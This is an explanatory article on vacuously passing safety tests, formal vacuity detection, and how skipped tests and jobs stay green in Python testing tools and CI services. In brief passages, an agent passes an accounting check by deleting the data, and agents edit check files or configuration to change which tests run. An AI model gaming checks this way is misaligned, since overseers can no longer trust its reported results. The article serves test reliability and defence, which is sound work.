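# Vacuously passing safety tests and silent skips in machine learning test suites

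## What does a passing safety test claim, and when is that claim empty?

A safety test checks that a program or AI system avoids a particular harm, such as leaking a password or deleting a file it shouldn't touch. People read a pass as evidence that a safeguard works, but a test can also pass because it never exercised the safeguard. This is called a vacuous pass. The term comes from logic, where any statement about all members of an empty collection counts as true. For example, if nobody visited today, then "every visitor today signed the guest book" is true. Vacuous passes occur both in ordinary tests of machine learning code and in evaluations of how AI systems behave. They are hard to notice because they look the same as other passes in the test results.

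### The parts of a test

A test is a small program that runs another program and checks the result. *Anatomy of a test*, a page in the documentation for the popular Python testing tool pytest, divides a test into four steps: arrange, act, assert and cleanup. The arrange step prepares the files, accounts or data that the test needs, and the act step triggers the behaviour being tested. An assertion is a statement that makes the test fail if a stated condition is false. Cleanup removes whatever the test left behind. A test passes unless an assertion fails or something crashes, so a test with no assertions passes whenever it runs without crashing.

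Projects keep their tests together in a suite. In many teams, a server runs the suite automatically on every proposed code change, a practice called continuous integration, and reports a single result, green if nothing failed and red if something did. A red result stops the change and somebody investigates, but a green one lets the change through and hardly anyone opens the log. The harness is the software that sets up a test, runs the system under test, records what happened and scores it. The oracle is whatever decides whether the observed behaviour was right, and may be a single assertion, a scoring rule or a second language model acting as judge.

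Some safety tests give an input to safeguard code, such as a prompt filter, a permission check or a monitor that raises an alarm, and check the output. Others evaluate behaviour by giving a model a task in which its own choices determine what happens next. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* defines a task as one test with defined inputs and success criteria, a trial as one attempt at a task, and a grader as the means of scoring the attempt. The grader may examine the transcript, which is the full record of what the model wrote and did, or the outcome, which is the state of the environment afterwards. The transcript and outcome can disagree. For example, an agent, meaning a language model together with the software that carries out its actions, may write that it has booked a flight when the database holds no reservation. Anthropic points out that evaluating an agent means evaluating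 the model and the software together. A fault in the software can therefore be mistaken for a trait of the model.

Every test also has a precondition that must be true for it to exercise the behaviour it is named after. An engineer who tests a filter for harmful prompts meets the precondition by writing a harmful prompt. In an evaluation, the precondition depends partly on the model's own actions, and the model may not take the actions required.

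### A guard on a delete tool

Suppose an agent works in a folder of its own, its workspace, and has a tool for deleting files. A guard sits between the model and the tool. It inspects the path in each request and blocks any path that leads outside the workspace. A test of the guard might look like this in Python:

```python
def test_guard_blocks_outside_path(tmp_path):
    workspace = tmp_path / "workspace"
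    workspace.mkdir()
    outside = tmp_path / "payroll.csv"
    outside.write_text("keep this")

    run_agent(workspace, "Delete the file ../payroll.csv")

    assert outside.exists()
```

The test creates a workspace with a payroll file just outside it, asks the agent to delete that file (the two dots mean "one folder up"), and asserts that the file still exists. The assertion is correct, and if the guard works the test passes. The result is just as green in four situations where the guard contributes nothing:

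1. The harness skips the test, perhaps because it needs a sandbox and the server has none.
2. The delete tool does not work. It raises an error on every path, or it returns "done" without touching the disk, and the payroll file would have survived with no guard at all.
3. A mock, meaning a stand-in with scripted behaviour, has replaced the guard for the duration of the test. The mock answers "blocked" because somebody wrote it to answer "blocked", and the guard's real code never runs.
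4. The model never calls the tool. It declines in words, misreads the request, asks a question or runs out of time.

In each of these situations, the suite would give the same result if the safeguard were removed from the program. A pass is vacuous when it would have occurred however the safeguard behaved, because the situation the test is about never arose or no check examined it.

The payroll file is invented, but similar cases have been published. *Doc2Harness* (Ge, Liu and colleagues, 2026) had language models build the software that surrounds a coding agent, and then tested the results. In one test, a scripted stand-in for the model tells the finished software to read a symbolic link, a file that points to another file, in this case one outside the workspace. The test passes if the target's content never appears in what the software sends back to the model. Software that blocks the read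 passes, but so does software whose read tool cannot read any file. Ge and colleagues call the second case a vacuous pass, and they accept a pass on this kind of test only if a positive control, a companion check that must produce a visible effect, also succeeds.

*Bounded Loops* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026), a study of the automatic checks that determine whether an agent has finished its work, describes a case similar to the model that never calls the tool. An agent started, found that a setting it needed was missing, and exited without doing anything. The log recorded a series of failed attempts, although none had taken place. The agent failed the checks because they required a finished piece of work. It would have passed a check that only tested whether a certain file was still there.

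### Why assertions of absence are fragile

Like the payroll test, most safety tests assert that something did not happen, such as a secret appearing in the output, a forbidden tool call or a harmful answer. *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) analyses such requirements as safety properties, which require that some bad thing never happens while a program runs. It distinguishes them from liveness properties, which require that some good thing eventually happens. If a run violates a safety property, there is an identifiable point after which no continuation can undo the violation. A safety property in this sense can never require that something eventually happen.

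The computer scientist Leslie Lamport gives the standard example in *Liveness*. Mutual exclusion is the rule that two processes must never be in the critical section, a certain stretch of code, at the same time. An algorithm trivially satisfies this rule if no process ever enters the critical section.

Alpern and Schneider also proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. A sensible specification for the delete tool requires that requests outside the workspace never succeed (safety) and that permitted requests inside it eventually do (liveness). The payroll test checks only the safety part, so a tool that deletes nothing passes it.

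A test cannot wait forever for an effect, but it can check a deadline, for instance that a file inside the workspace disappears within ten seconds. Lamport classes a deadline as a safety property too, because a finite part of the run is enough to show that the program missed it. But an idle program fails this test, so whether the assertion requires any effect matters more to a tester than its formal label.

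Negative assertions have a further weakness. They rule out only one state, so they pass in every other state, including most of those that a malfunction would produce. Cypress' *Assertions*, a documentation page for a web application testing tool, gives the example of a to-do list that holds two items, to which the test adds a third. An assertion that the list now holds three items passes wrongly if the application adds a blank entry instead. An assertion that the list no longer holds two items also passes wrongly if the application does that, deletes an item or wipes the whole list.

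A test that checks every item in a set can also pass because the set is empty. Bhardwaj and colleagues examined one such check for a task in which an agent had to repair a set of accounts. The check required that debits equal credits and that every transaction have a category, and an empty ledger meets both conditions. They found the same fault in the tests of their own software. When they disabled the step that registers tools, so that the program had none, a security test named "no tool takes a filesystem path" still passed. They argue that reviewers miss such faults because each assertion, read on its own, is a true statement of the requirement.

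Safeguard rules can be empty in the same way. *Auditing the Hand-Written Inputs of Learned Access Control* (2026) describes a permission rule that restricts "Registered Private Receivers" in a system where every private receiver was unregistered, so the rule blocked nobody. It still passed its soundness check, which verifies only that a rule covers no request the system grants. An analyst reading the certificate would have believed the restriction was in force.

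In evaluations of behaviour, how easily an agent can get an empty pass depends on how the benchmark treats inaction. *BARC-Bench* (2026) gives agents ordinary requests with a hidden danger and counts a task as reliably safe if none of five attempts contains a violation. By that formula alone, an agent that crashed at start-up five times would count as safe. *OSGuard* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate a computer, counts a run as successful only if the agent also completes the task, and gives no credit for doing nothing. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) uses a separate mark, "NA", for runs in which a technical failure makes it impossible to tell whether the agent would have acted safely.

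Some robot models output only movements and cannot refuse in words, so *Look Before You Jump In* (2026), a benchmark of household hazards, records a refusal when the gripper stays near its starting point and touches nothing. In a hazardous scene, a robot that recognised the danger gets the same mark as one that froze for some other reason, which is why the separate scoring of harmless control scenes is so important.

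*Four Ways to Forge a Bundle My Own Verifier Calls Clean* (Hill, 2026), a case study of a program that verifies evidence about AI agents, traces all the vacuous passes found there to a single mistake, asserting that something is absent without proving that the detector can fire. The same applies to the payroll test, where finding the file still there means something only if the test could have ended with the file gone.

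### Failures that resemble a vacuous pass

Several other faults leave a suite green when it should not be, and they call for different repairs.

In a silent skip, a test or part of one does not run, and its absence neither changes the overall verdict nor draws anyone's attention. The skipped payroll test never reported a pass, so the empty claim is that of the green build, which people take to cover the test. Bhardwaj and colleagues found three test files that would vanish from the suite on operating systems other than their own, because a condition at the top of each file crashed before the testing tool had finished collecting the tests. Counting the tests that ran exposes a silent skip but not a broken delete tool, because the test of that tool runs to the end and its assertion executes. An intermediate case is the rotten green test, which *Rotten green tests in Java, Pharo and Python*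 (Aranega, Delplanque and colleagues, 2021) defines as a test that passes although some or all of its assertions never execute.

A weak oracle examines a real event but accepts too much. If the guard fails and the agent replaces the payroll file with an empty file of the same name, the assertion that the file exists still holds. *OSGuard* includes hashes, short values computed from a file's contents, among its checks, and a hash would catch the substitution. The weaker assertion would still fail if the agent only deleted the file, whereas a test whose delete tool does not work cannot fail whatever the guard does. A test can also have both faults. Hill admits to having scored any nonzero exit code, which a program returns to report an error, as a correct refusal. A program that crashes before it reaches the safeguard also returns a nonzero code, so it would be scored the same way.

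A flaky test gives different verdicts on the same code. Agents vary from run to run, so Anthropic runs several trials of each task. Repeated trials don't expose a broken delete tool, because the test passes every time, and a vacuous pass may well be the most stable result in the suite. When the model calls the tool in only some trials, flaky results can point to a faulty guard, because the payroll test fails in exactly the trials where the model made the call. A team that dismisses those failures as noise is left with only the vacuous passes.

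A vacuous pass also differs from exploiting the grader, which requires some action by the system under test. An agent may edit the file that contains the check, or add a configuration file that changes which tests run. Bhardwaj and colleagues tested both kinds of tampering on their own software, which is designed to block them. A vacuous pass can occur even when the model behaves well, but an agent can also exploit one. Because an empty ledger balanced, the easiest way for an agent to pass the accounting check was to delete the books. The instruction not to delete any rows appeared only in the prompt, and nothing enforced it. The repaired check also asserts that all the original transactions are still in the ledger.

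## Can a vacuous pass be defined exactly?

Many safety requirements have the form "if P, then Q". For the delete guard, P is "the agent asks to delete a path outside its workspace" and Q is "the guard blocks the request". In logic, such a conditional is false only when P is true and Q is false, so it is true whenever P is false. If the agent never asks to delete such a path, the requirement holds even if the guard is broken or missing. This is called vacuous truth, and vacuous passes are named after it.

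Hardware verifiers named this problem antecedent failure. A rule of the form "whenever p, then q" has it in any system where p, the antecedent, can never be true. Gurfinkel and Chechik (2010), in *Robust Vacuity for Branching Temporal Logic*, trace the term to a 1994 paper by Beatty and Bryant on verifying a microprocessor. Later researchers extended the definition to any part of a requirement and gave a mechanical test for it.

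### A request that nobody sends

The definition comes from model checking, a method for proving that a design meets a requirement. An engineer describes the design as a model, which lists its possible states and the moves between them, and writes the requirement as a formula. A program called a model checker then examines every state the design can reach, so its result covers every possible run, whereas a test suite tries only some inputs. If the formula fails, the tool prints a counterexample, a run that breaks the requirement. Ben-David and Kupferman point out in *A Framework for Ranking Vacuity Results* that most tools print nothing further if the formula holds.

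The standard example is a component that shares out access to something, such as a memory bus. Every request must eventually receive a grant:

AG(req → AF grant)

Here A means "on every possible run", G means "at every moment" and F means "now or at some later moment". In words, whenever there is a request, a grant eventually follows on every continuation of the run.

Suppose the engineer models the component's surroundings incorrectly, so that they never send a request. The model checker finds req false in every reachable state, which makes the conditional true, so the formula holds. It would still hold if somebody deleted the code that issues grants. As Gurfinkel and Chechik observe, the surroundings alone guarantee the result, so any component placed in them would pass.

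### Replacing part of the formula

Beer and colleagues at IBM's research laboratory in Haifa gave the first general definition of a vacuous pass in *Efficient Detection of Vacuity in ACTL Formulas* (conference paper 1997, journal version 2001). A formula passes vacuously in a model if it holds there and has some part, called a subformula, that could be replaced with anything without changing the result. In the system without requests, AF grant is such a part, because the formula only requires a grant after a request.

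A part of a formula has infinitely many possible replacements, but the checker needs to try only one if the part occurs once. It uses whichever constant, true or false, makes the formula hardest to satisfy. If the formula still holds, it would hold with any other replacement. The constant is false for a part under an even number of negations and true for a part under an odd number. The arrow counts as a negation of req, because "if req, then grant" means "no req, or grant". So the checker replaces grant with false when testing grant, and req with true when testing req.

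If grant is replaced by false, every request must lead to something impossible, so the formula holds only if no request ever occurs (AG ¬req). If req is replaced by true, the condition disappears and grants must keep coming with or without requests (AG AF grant). The table shows the results for three systems. In the two that receive requests, a run can also contain no requests.

| Formula | No requests and no grants | Grants only on request | Grants in rotation, asked for or not |
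|---|---|---|---|
| AG(req → AF grant), the original | holds | holds | holds |
| AG ¬req, "no request ever occurs" | holds | fails | fails |
| AG AF grant, "grants keep coming" | fails | fails | holds |

All three systems meet the original requirement, but only the one that grants on request meets it non-vacuously. The silent system passes vacuously because the precondition never arises. The rotating system also counts as vacuous under the definition, although many engineers would see nothing wrong with it.

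When the replaced formula AG ¬req fails, the model checker prints a counterexample, which is a run containing a request. Since the original formula holds on every run, this run must also contain the grant. Beer and colleagues called such a run an interesting witness because it satisfies the original formula non-vacuously. An engineer can read the witness and judge whether its request resembles those the finished design will receive.

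### The same replacement on the delete guard

For the guard, the rule is G(outside → blocked), where "outside" means that the agent asks to delete a path outside the workspace. The rule omits the A because a trial is a single run. Replacing "blocked" with false gives G ¬outside, which means that no such request ever arrives. If the model declined in words, G ¬outside is true of the trial and the pass is vacuous. If the model made the call and the guard blocked it, G ¬outside is false and the transcript is an interesting witness.

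The Python test of the payroll file, however, omits this rule and asserts only that the file exists. That assertion has no precondition, so the only part to replace is "the file exists", and replacing it with false makes the assertion fail in every trial. The pass is therefore not vacuous by Beer and colleagues' definition, even if the model did nothing. Replacement can show that a precondition was never met only if the tester has written that precondition into the requirement.

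Even then, replacement cannot expose a broken delete tool. Take the rule "if the agent asks to delete the file, the file survives", and suppose the agent does ask. Replacing the condition with true gives "the file survives", which holds whether the guard works or the tool is broken. Both cases produce the same sequence of requests and files, so no change to the formula can separate them. The same is true of a mock that answers "blocked", because a block still follows the request. Telling these cases apart requires changing the program, as in mutation testing, for example by removing the guard and running the test again.

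Bhardwaj and colleagues took the word "vacuity" from model checking but define it by removing a different thing, the work being checked. They call a completion check vacuous if it passes when that work is absent or empty. They prove that an agent facing such a check can finish in one attempt by deleting the work. Their catalogue of automated tasks contained 47 such checks, all in code that had shipped and passed review. One, which they had written to catch invented legal citations, built its search pattern from the list of genuine references. The pattern never matched a made-up case from an unknown series of law reports, so the check never examined it. The payroll assertion is not vacuous in this sense either, since it fails on an empty disk, but it does not detect that an action is missing.

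### How common are vacuous passes?

Beer and colleagues wrote that "typically 20% of specifications pass vacuously" during the first verification runs of a new hardware design, and that these passes always pointed to a real problem in the design, its specification or its modelled environment. Later papers on vacuity often repeat the 20% figure, but it reflects one industrial group's experience, is given without the number of designs or formulas, and covers only first runs, when fresh mistakes are most likely. It shows that people who write formal requirements for a living often write ones that pass vacuously without noticing, but it is not an estimate of how often tests of AI systems do so.

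In *Vacuum Cleaning CTL Formulae*, Purandare and Somenzi checked 588 formulas on 88 models, which ranged from a floating-point multiplier to tic-tac-toe. They found that 470 formulas held, 100 of them vacuously, which is 17% of all the formulas and 21% of those that held. The narrower procedure of Beer and colleagues, applied to the 411 formulas it can handle, flagged only 34. The rate therefore depends heavily on how many parts of each formula the checker tries to replace.

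The extra alarms were often useful. On the multiplier, the narrow procedure reported nothing. When Purandare and Somenzi replaced each of the smallest parts of one formula in turn, the formula still held after 20 of the 24 replacements. These results led them to an input that the modelled environment never set, and to an overflow that could corrupt the result's exponent. In a model of dining philosophers, a classic puzzle about sharing chopsticks, the alarms showed only that the same rule could be written more briefly.

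Detection is now routine in hardware. Most industrial model-checking tools include it, according to *timed vacuity*, which extends the idea to real-time systems. But it is not always on by default. Certora's *Vacuity*, a documentation page for a program verifier, gives the example of a rule that requires x to be greater than y and y to be greater than x. No input meets both requirements, so the tool finds no counterexample and marks the rule as verified. The user must request a separate sanity check to learn that the rule is meaningless. *Closing the Loop on LLM-Generated RTL Assertions with Quality-Aware Formal Verification* (2026) also lists vacuous passes among the risks when language models write assertions about hardware.

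### False alarms

Other researchers dispute that a vacuous pass always signals a problem. Ben-David and Kupferman discuss the rule that whenever a car approaches a traffic light, the light eventually turns green. Many lights turn green in rotation, whether or not a car is waiting. They also satisfy the stronger rule that green keeps coming back, so the definition declares the original rule vacuous even though the light works as intended. Replacing it with the stronger rule would not help, because engineers apply the same generic rules to many kinds of traffic light, including those that turn green only when a car is waiting. Designers stop reading alarms if too many are of this kind, so some tools report only selected cases.

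Ben-David and Kupferman propose ranking the alarms by probability. They imagine a random run in which each signal is on or off with equal chance at every step. The chance of seeing no request in n steps is 1/2ⁿ, which approaches zero as the run gets longer, while a ready signal keeps recurring with probability 1. A system that satisfies "no request ever occurs" therefore does what almost no random run would do, so that alarm ranks highest and the alarm for "ready keeps recurring" ranks lowest. Real systems don't behave randomly in this way, but the resulting order agrees with what engineers already found alarming.

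In *Vacuity in practice*, Ben-David, Copty and colleagues (2015) report only antecedent failure, extended to conditions that unfold over time. In their experience, this kind of vacuity always indicates a problem, and finding it adds almost nothing to the running time. This evidence also comes from experience, but it supports the Haifa group's claim of "always" for the case closest to safety testing, in which the precondition never arose.

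### When the verdict depends on wording

Another objection is that the result can depend on details that should not matter. Gurfinkel and Chechik, building on work by Armoni and colleagues, show this for formulas in which the same part occurs more than once. Their example is the rule that, from every state, a signal p is either true in all the next states or false in all of them. In a model whose only state leads back to itself, there is just one next state, so any formula put in place of p also satisfies the rule, and the rule is vacuous in p.

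Suppose this model gains a component unrelated to p, with a signal q that can be true or false. The rule still holds for p but fails when q replaces p, so the pass is no longer vacuous. Adding the phrase "in the previous state" to the formula language can also make a vacuous pass non-vacuous, even though the formula and the model stay the same.

To fix this, Gurfinkel and Chechik define vacuity by behaviour. They count a part as irrelevant only if replacing it with any assignment of true and false to the states leaves the result the same. This must hold in the original model and in every model bisimilar to it, meaning that each model can match the other's moves step by step. In the worst case, the computation needed grows exponentially for CTL, a common language for such formulas. For formulas that describe only what holds on all runs, though, detecting a vacuous pass is no harder than ordinary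 model checking. All these definitions agree when a part occurs only once, as in the request formula and the rule for the guard.

A specification can also be vacuous before any system exists. In *A Framework for Inherent Vacuity*, Fisman, Kupferman and colleagues give the example of two rules, one requiring an eventual grant whenever the system is busy and the other requiring one whenever it is not. Together they require only that grants keep coming, whether or not the system is busy. The paper calls a specification inherently vacuous if it is equivalent to a version with one part replaced by an arbitrary signal. It proves that this happens exactly when every system that satisfies the specification does so vacuously.

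The proof suggests that testers who judge vacuity one trial at a time will get false alarms on rules that allow alternatives. If each part of a formula matters in some system, those systems can be combined into a larger one in which every part matters, but this argument fails for a system with only one run. For example, suppose the rule is "the guard blocks the request or the model declines". In a trial where the model declines, the rule is satisfied whatever the guard does, so the guard's half looks redundant. Neither half is redundant across a suite that also includes trials where only the guard blocks the request.

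### From every run to a set of tests

Ball and Kupferman's *Vacuity in Testing* extends the definition to test suites. A suite passes vacuously if it would also pass a specification that is harder to satisfy. The paper distinguishes strong vacuity, which is a property of the system, from weak vacuity, which may be a property of the suite alone. If no request can ever occur, the design or specification needs another look, but if requests can occur and no test produces one, the suite needs more tests.

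One of their examples is a procedure that should change every 01 in a string of digits to 21. When it reaches 00, it mistakenly copies both digits and moves on, so it misses a 01 that begins with the second zero. The input 01101000 exercises every branch of the procedure and produces the correct output, so the test is complete by the usual measure of code coverage even though it misses the bug. The specification is itself a small program that compares input with output, and this test never runs its branch for strings beginning 001. The simplest input that should reach that branch is 001, for which the procedure gives the wrong output. Marking which branches of the specification ran takes little more work than running the tests.

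For a recorded run, the check can be even simpler. *Formal Requirement Elicitation and Debugging for Testing and Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2016), which deals with software that controls physical machines, calls a recording vacuous if the rule's precondition never occurs in it. If a rule concerns speeds above 100 in the first 40 time units, a recording in which the speed never exceeds 100 during that time does not test the rule. The method needs only the recording, so it works equally well on an agent's transcript.

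### Systems that vary from run to run

Ball and Kupferman assume a deterministic system, in which the same input always produces the same run, so a test either always meets its precondition or never does. With an agent, the same test can be vacuous on one run and informative on another. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of ways to specify and verify agent behaviour, likewise concludes that the randomness of language models breaks the assumptions of classical model checking.

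Strong and weak vacuity also become hard to tell apart. A model checker visits every reachable state, so it can prove that no request ever occurs, but nobody can list every state of a language model. An agent that makes the dangerous call in 10% of trials will make no such call in about 12% of batches of 20 trials. A tester who sees no such call in 20 trials can't tell whether the agent never makes it or the batch was too small.

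Bacchiani (2026), in *Satisfaction Is Not Explanation*, replaces the yes-or-no verdict with a score for learned behaviour. In one example, an agent crosses a frozen lake and must reach a goal, avoid holes, and visit a reset square if it has stepped on an activation square. Two paths of eight moves both succeed and earn the same reward. One path crosses the activation square and later the reset square, while the other avoids the activation square, so the reset rule never applies. To tell them apart, Bacchiani replaces "reset" with false, as in model checking, and looks at whether the run still satisfies the specification. The score is

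V = 1 − Pr(the part mattered | the run satisfied the specification)

Suppose an agent asks to delete the payroll file in three of ten trials and the guard blocks all three requests. All ten trials satisfy the rule, but the block mattered in only three, so seven of the ten passes are vacuous and V is 0.7. V is 1 when every pass is vacuous, and undefined when no trial satisfies the rule.

Bacchiani also computes the lowest score that any sufficiently successful behaviour could get in the same environment. If that score is 1, the environment itself makes the pass vacuous, as it would if the agent had no delete tool. If a lower score was possible, the agent avoided the situation by its own choices, which may be what its developers wanted. The trial is then evidence about the model but still not about the guard.

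These calculations are exact because Bacchiani's environments are small enough for a computer to enumerate. With a language model, a tester can only estimate the score from a sample of trials. The tester also needs a reliable way to recognise when the precondition has been met. In a circuit, a request is a signal on a wire, and a tool call leaves an equally clear record. But the tester has to judge whether a prompt was harmful or whether a model detected a danger, and a wrong judgement can hide a vacuous pass or lead the tester to report one that did not occur.

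## How does a test that never ran end up in a green build?

A vacuity check can only examine tests that run, and many tests in a machine learning suite never run. The continuous integration server usually checks only the testing tool's exit code, where 0 means success and any other number means failure. Whether a missing test fails the build therefore depends on which exit code the tool returns when a test doesn't run, and the rules for this differ between stages of a run.

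### Collection and deselection

Before running any tests, a testing tool searches the project for them, a step called collection. According to *unittest*, the manual for Python's built-in testing tool by Purcell, Drake and Hettinger, the search by default covers only files whose names match `test*.py`. It also leaves out subdirectories that lack an `__init__.py` file. If somebody saves the payroll test as `guard_checks.py`, the tool never opens it. The file doesn't appear in the log either, because the tool has no list of the tests it should have found.

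If pytest finds no tests, it returns exit code 5, according to its *Exit codes* documentation. Unittest used to return 0. In *Unittest: Fail if zero tests were discovered*, the online discussion that led to the change, a Debian developer wrote that packages commonly ran zero tests because unittest needed to be told exactly where to look for them. A suite that had been running could also drop to zero if its tests moved in a new version. Another participant had been searching through Python versions for the one that introduced a fault, and the search tool counted an old version that did not yet contain the test as a success.

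Unittest has also returned 5 for an empty run since Python 3.12. Debian's packaging software ignored the new code at first to ease the move to that version, as a developer explained in *Bug#1024971* (2024). The code protects only against an empty run, so if pytest collects 900 tests but misses the one file that holds the safety tests, it still returns 0.

A user can also run only the tests whose names contain a certain word, which deselects the rest. Code Maven's *No test selected* shows a run in which pytest collected five tests, deselected all five and exited with code 5. Continuous integration systems treat that code as a failure, which can be confusing because the log contains no failed test. But a single matching test is enough to avoid that exit code. Suppose a safety job selects tests with "guard" in their names, and a developer renames all but one of them so that they no longer match.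 If the remaining test passes, the job stays green even though the others never ran.

### Skips and expected failures

A marker in the code can make pytest skip a test it has already collected. The `skip` marker always applies, `skipif` applies when a condition is true, and the function `importorskip` skips tests if Python cannot load a certain package. pytest's *How to use skip and xfail to deal with tests* presents these as ways to handle tests that can't succeed on some machines "while keeping the test suite green". The summary counts the skipped tests but by default omits the details, including why they were skipped.

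A run that skips every test also counts as a success. In its source code, pytest returns exit code 5 only if it collected no tests, and a skipped test has usually been collected. In an example from Purcell and colleagues, unittest skips all four tests, then prints "Ran 4 tests in 0.005s" and "OK (skipped=4)".

For a short time, Python 3.12 treated runs in which every test was skipped as errors. In *3.12 starts to return an error*, the GitHub user fishy complained that this broke the build of Apache Thrift, a library that lets programs exchange data. One of its test files contained 11 tests of encrypted connections. Somebody had switched them all off, apparently because they were failing, with the note "failing SSL test to be fixed in subsequent pull request". Under Python 3.11 the file had produced "OK (skipped=11)".

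Python's developers restored the old result in CPython's *GH-113661*, on the grounds that exit code 5 was meant to detect a suite that the tool had failed to find. A participant in the *Unittest* discussion had argued that finding no tests is probably a mistake, while skipping every test is probably intentional. The skip in Thrift was certainly intentional. But with the old result restored, a file of security tests can go unrun indefinitely while the tool reports success every time.

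A skip can also apply in cases its developers didn't intend. `importorskip` was designed to skip tests when a package is missing, but it also skipped them when the package was present but broken, for example after a compilation error. Pytest's developers admit in *Changed importError to ModuleNotFoundError* that `importorskip` "would still silently skip the test" when most users would rather see the error. Since version 9.1, the function by default skips only if the package is missing.

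Lightrun's *importorskip decorator on one test skips entire module* reproduces a report from a developer who had attached `importorskip` to one of the two tests in a file. The other test asserted something false, so it would have failed if it had run. But `importorskip` takes effect as soon as Python reads the file, so pytest abandoned the whole file and printed "collected 0 items / 1 skipped". According to pytest's source code, a skip at this level prevents the collection of every test in the file, including those defined above it. Pytest would also have reported one skip for a file of 200 tests, so skip counts can greatly understate how many tests did not run.

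Developers can mark a test they know will fail as an expected failure, which pytest calls `xfail`. Pytest normally runs the test and disregards the failure, although an option stops it from running the test at all. Suppose a team marks the payroll test this way because the guard has a known bug. Any failure then counts as the expected one, even a crash before the request reaches the guard, unless the marker names the type of error. If the team fixes the guard and later breaks it again, pytest by default returns 0 throughout. In strict mode, an unexpected pass fails the suite, so somebody has to remove the marker once the bug is fixed. Unittest has worked that way since Python 3.4, according to Python's *unittest* documentation.

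The table shows the exit codes in current versions, assuming that nothing else went wrong.

| What happened | pytest | unittest |
|---|---|---|
| The tool found no tests | 5 | 5 |
| A selector excluded every test | 5 | 5 |
| The tool skipped every test it found | 0 | 0 |
| A test failed as expected | 0 | 0 |
| A test passed despite an expected-failure marker | 0, or 1 in strict mode | 1 |

### When the whole job is missing

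The testing tool runs inside a job, a series of steps on one machine, and a workflow groups several jobs together. On GitHub, the largest site for sharing code, a project can require certain jobs to succeed before anyone merges a change. But according to GitHub's *Status checks*, a skipped job reports "Success" and doesn't block the merge, even if the job is required. The job's page shows the message "This check was skipped", as described in GitHub's *Control jobs with conditions*.

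The result depends on what caused the skip. GitHub's *Troubleshooting required status checks* distinguishes three cases:

- If a filter stops the whole workflow, for instance because the change touches no file in a certain folder, its checks remain "Pending" and block the merge.
- If a condition on a single job is false, the job reports "Success".
- If a job depends on another job that failed, GitHub skips it, and it may not block the merge.

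A team can therefore turn a blocked merge into a permitted one by moving the same condition from the workflow to the job, and a team tired of blocked merges has a reason to do so. It is worse for safety tests when a job is skipped because an earlier job failed. If a project requires its safety job but not the build job it depends on, a change that breaks the build also stops the safety tests from running, and GitHub may still allow the merge. GitHub's remedy is the condition `always()`, which makes the dependent job run whether or not the earlier jobs succeeded.

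CircleCI, a competing service, announced in *Skipped Status Will Now Return Success* (2025) that it would adopt GitHub's rule, then postponed the change after feedback from users and later dropped it. CircleCI's *Status Checks for Skipped Jobs in GitHub App Integration* describes the replacement, in which the service sends GitHub no status for a skipped job, so a required check must run and pass before the merge.

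### Why machine learning suites skip so much

Machine learning code has to work on many kinds of hardware, and no single server has them all. PyTorch, a widely used machine learning library, generates many of its tests from templates. One template can produce a separate test for each combination of device and number format, such as `test_matmul_cuda_float32` for matrix multiplication on an NVIDIA graphics processor (GPU). A server without a GPU can run only some of these. Markers also restrict some tests to certain devices, and slow tests run only if someone sets a variable.

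Tests that involve a trained model have even more requirements. The developer may have to accept a licence before downloading the weights. A hosted model requires an API key, which maintainers are reluctant to expose to code from outside contributors. Each call costs money, and a large model takes time to load and run. A safety test of an agent may need a model, a sandbox and several trials, so it is likely to be among the first tests skipped.

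Maintainers also remove tests from the set that can block a change because of time limits and flakiness. PyTorch keeps a branch called viable/strict, a version of its code that passes all the essential tests. *viable/strict CI Jobs* (2026) tells maintainers to remove a job from the blocking set if it fails on more than 15% of commits over seven days, except during wider breakages. Jobs that make the test runs too slow are also removed. Maintainers can mark most jobs as unstable by opening an issue with a certain title. An unstable job keeps running but can't block a change.

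In *About PyTorch CI*, a discussion on the developers' forum, a maintainer explained that PyTorch's bot automatically disregards failures that already existed in the version a change started from. The software that tracks disabled and slow tests is in a separate repository, so a developer who reads only the test file may not see that a test is disabled. These rules spare contributors from failures they didn't cause, but they also let a test keep failing without blocking anyone's changes.

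A task in software company Red Hat's tracker shows how a visible failure can become a silent skip. *Implement Test Exclusions for Green RHEL CI Builds*, by Subin George, proposes excluding about 215 PyTorch tests, out of some 20,400, because they fail on the company's version of Linux. Of these, 189 fail because CUTLASS, a library for matrix operations on GPUs, is not installed. Another 24 fail because of a problem with half-precision numbers on one type of GPU. The stated aim is to get green builds "without losing test coverage", with 99% of the tests still running.

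That percentage is an average over the whole library. All 189 tests come from the file that checks PyTorch's CUTLASS support, so excluding them would remove most or all of the evidence about that component while barely changing the total. The build is currently red, as it should be, because a library is missing, and installing that library would let the tests run. The plan requires an issue number for every exclusion, which would leave a record. The task is still marked as unresolved, so the exclusions may never have taken effect.

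### An unread file looks like a clean file

Skips are just as misleading in software that searches other programs for security flaws. Evron (2026), in *Where AI Vulnerability Discovery Harnesses Go Quiet*, examined 12 open-source scanners that use language models to do this. When a scanner finds nothing, its report usually looks the same whether the code is clean, the model read the flawed code and missed the flaw, the flawed code never reached the model, or a later step discarded the finding.

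Evron calls a skip silent if nothing delivered to the user reveals it. The scanner's report, its exit status, and any output file named in its documentation count as delivered. To reveal a skip, one of these must identify the skipped item or give a count of skips that the user can tie to it. A message in the console log is not enough. A total that drops from eight scanned files to seven is not enough either, because it doesn't show which file is missing or that the scanner left one out.

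To compare six scanners, Evron wrote a small web application with a serious flaw: it executes any code a visitor sends. Evron put the flawed code in a file with no extension, in a folder called `tests`, under a comment that falsely described the file as generated by a tool, and ran each scanner's file-selection code on the application. All six dropped the flawed code before it reached a model, four because of the missing extension, one because of the folder and one because of the comment. Only the report from Visa's scanner showed the skip, as one exclusion under `tests`. All six selected the same code when it was in an ordinary Python file.

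Evron ran only the selection step, so a model that can open files itself might still have found the flaw. The study also gives no rate for real projects, since Evron chose the scanners as illustrations and helps maintain two of them. But ordinary code can trigger the same rules without anyone trying to hide a flaw. The version of Rivian's scanner that Evron studied skipped every path containing the letters "log", including `auth/login.py`.

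One skip can also keep another from being recorded. A scanner called OpenAnt normally counts the test files it leaves out, but it checks file extensions first, so it discarded Evron's file before the step that would have counted it.

### A safety test that runs nowhere

The same thing can happen when a project spreads its tests over several servers. Suppose the project behind the delete guard has five tests and three server configurations. The server that checks each pull request (a proposed change) has a sandbox but no GPU. The nightly server has a GPU but no sandbox. The weekly server has neither, only an API key for a hosted model. The payroll test needs a sandbox to contain the deletions and a GPU to run the agent's model.

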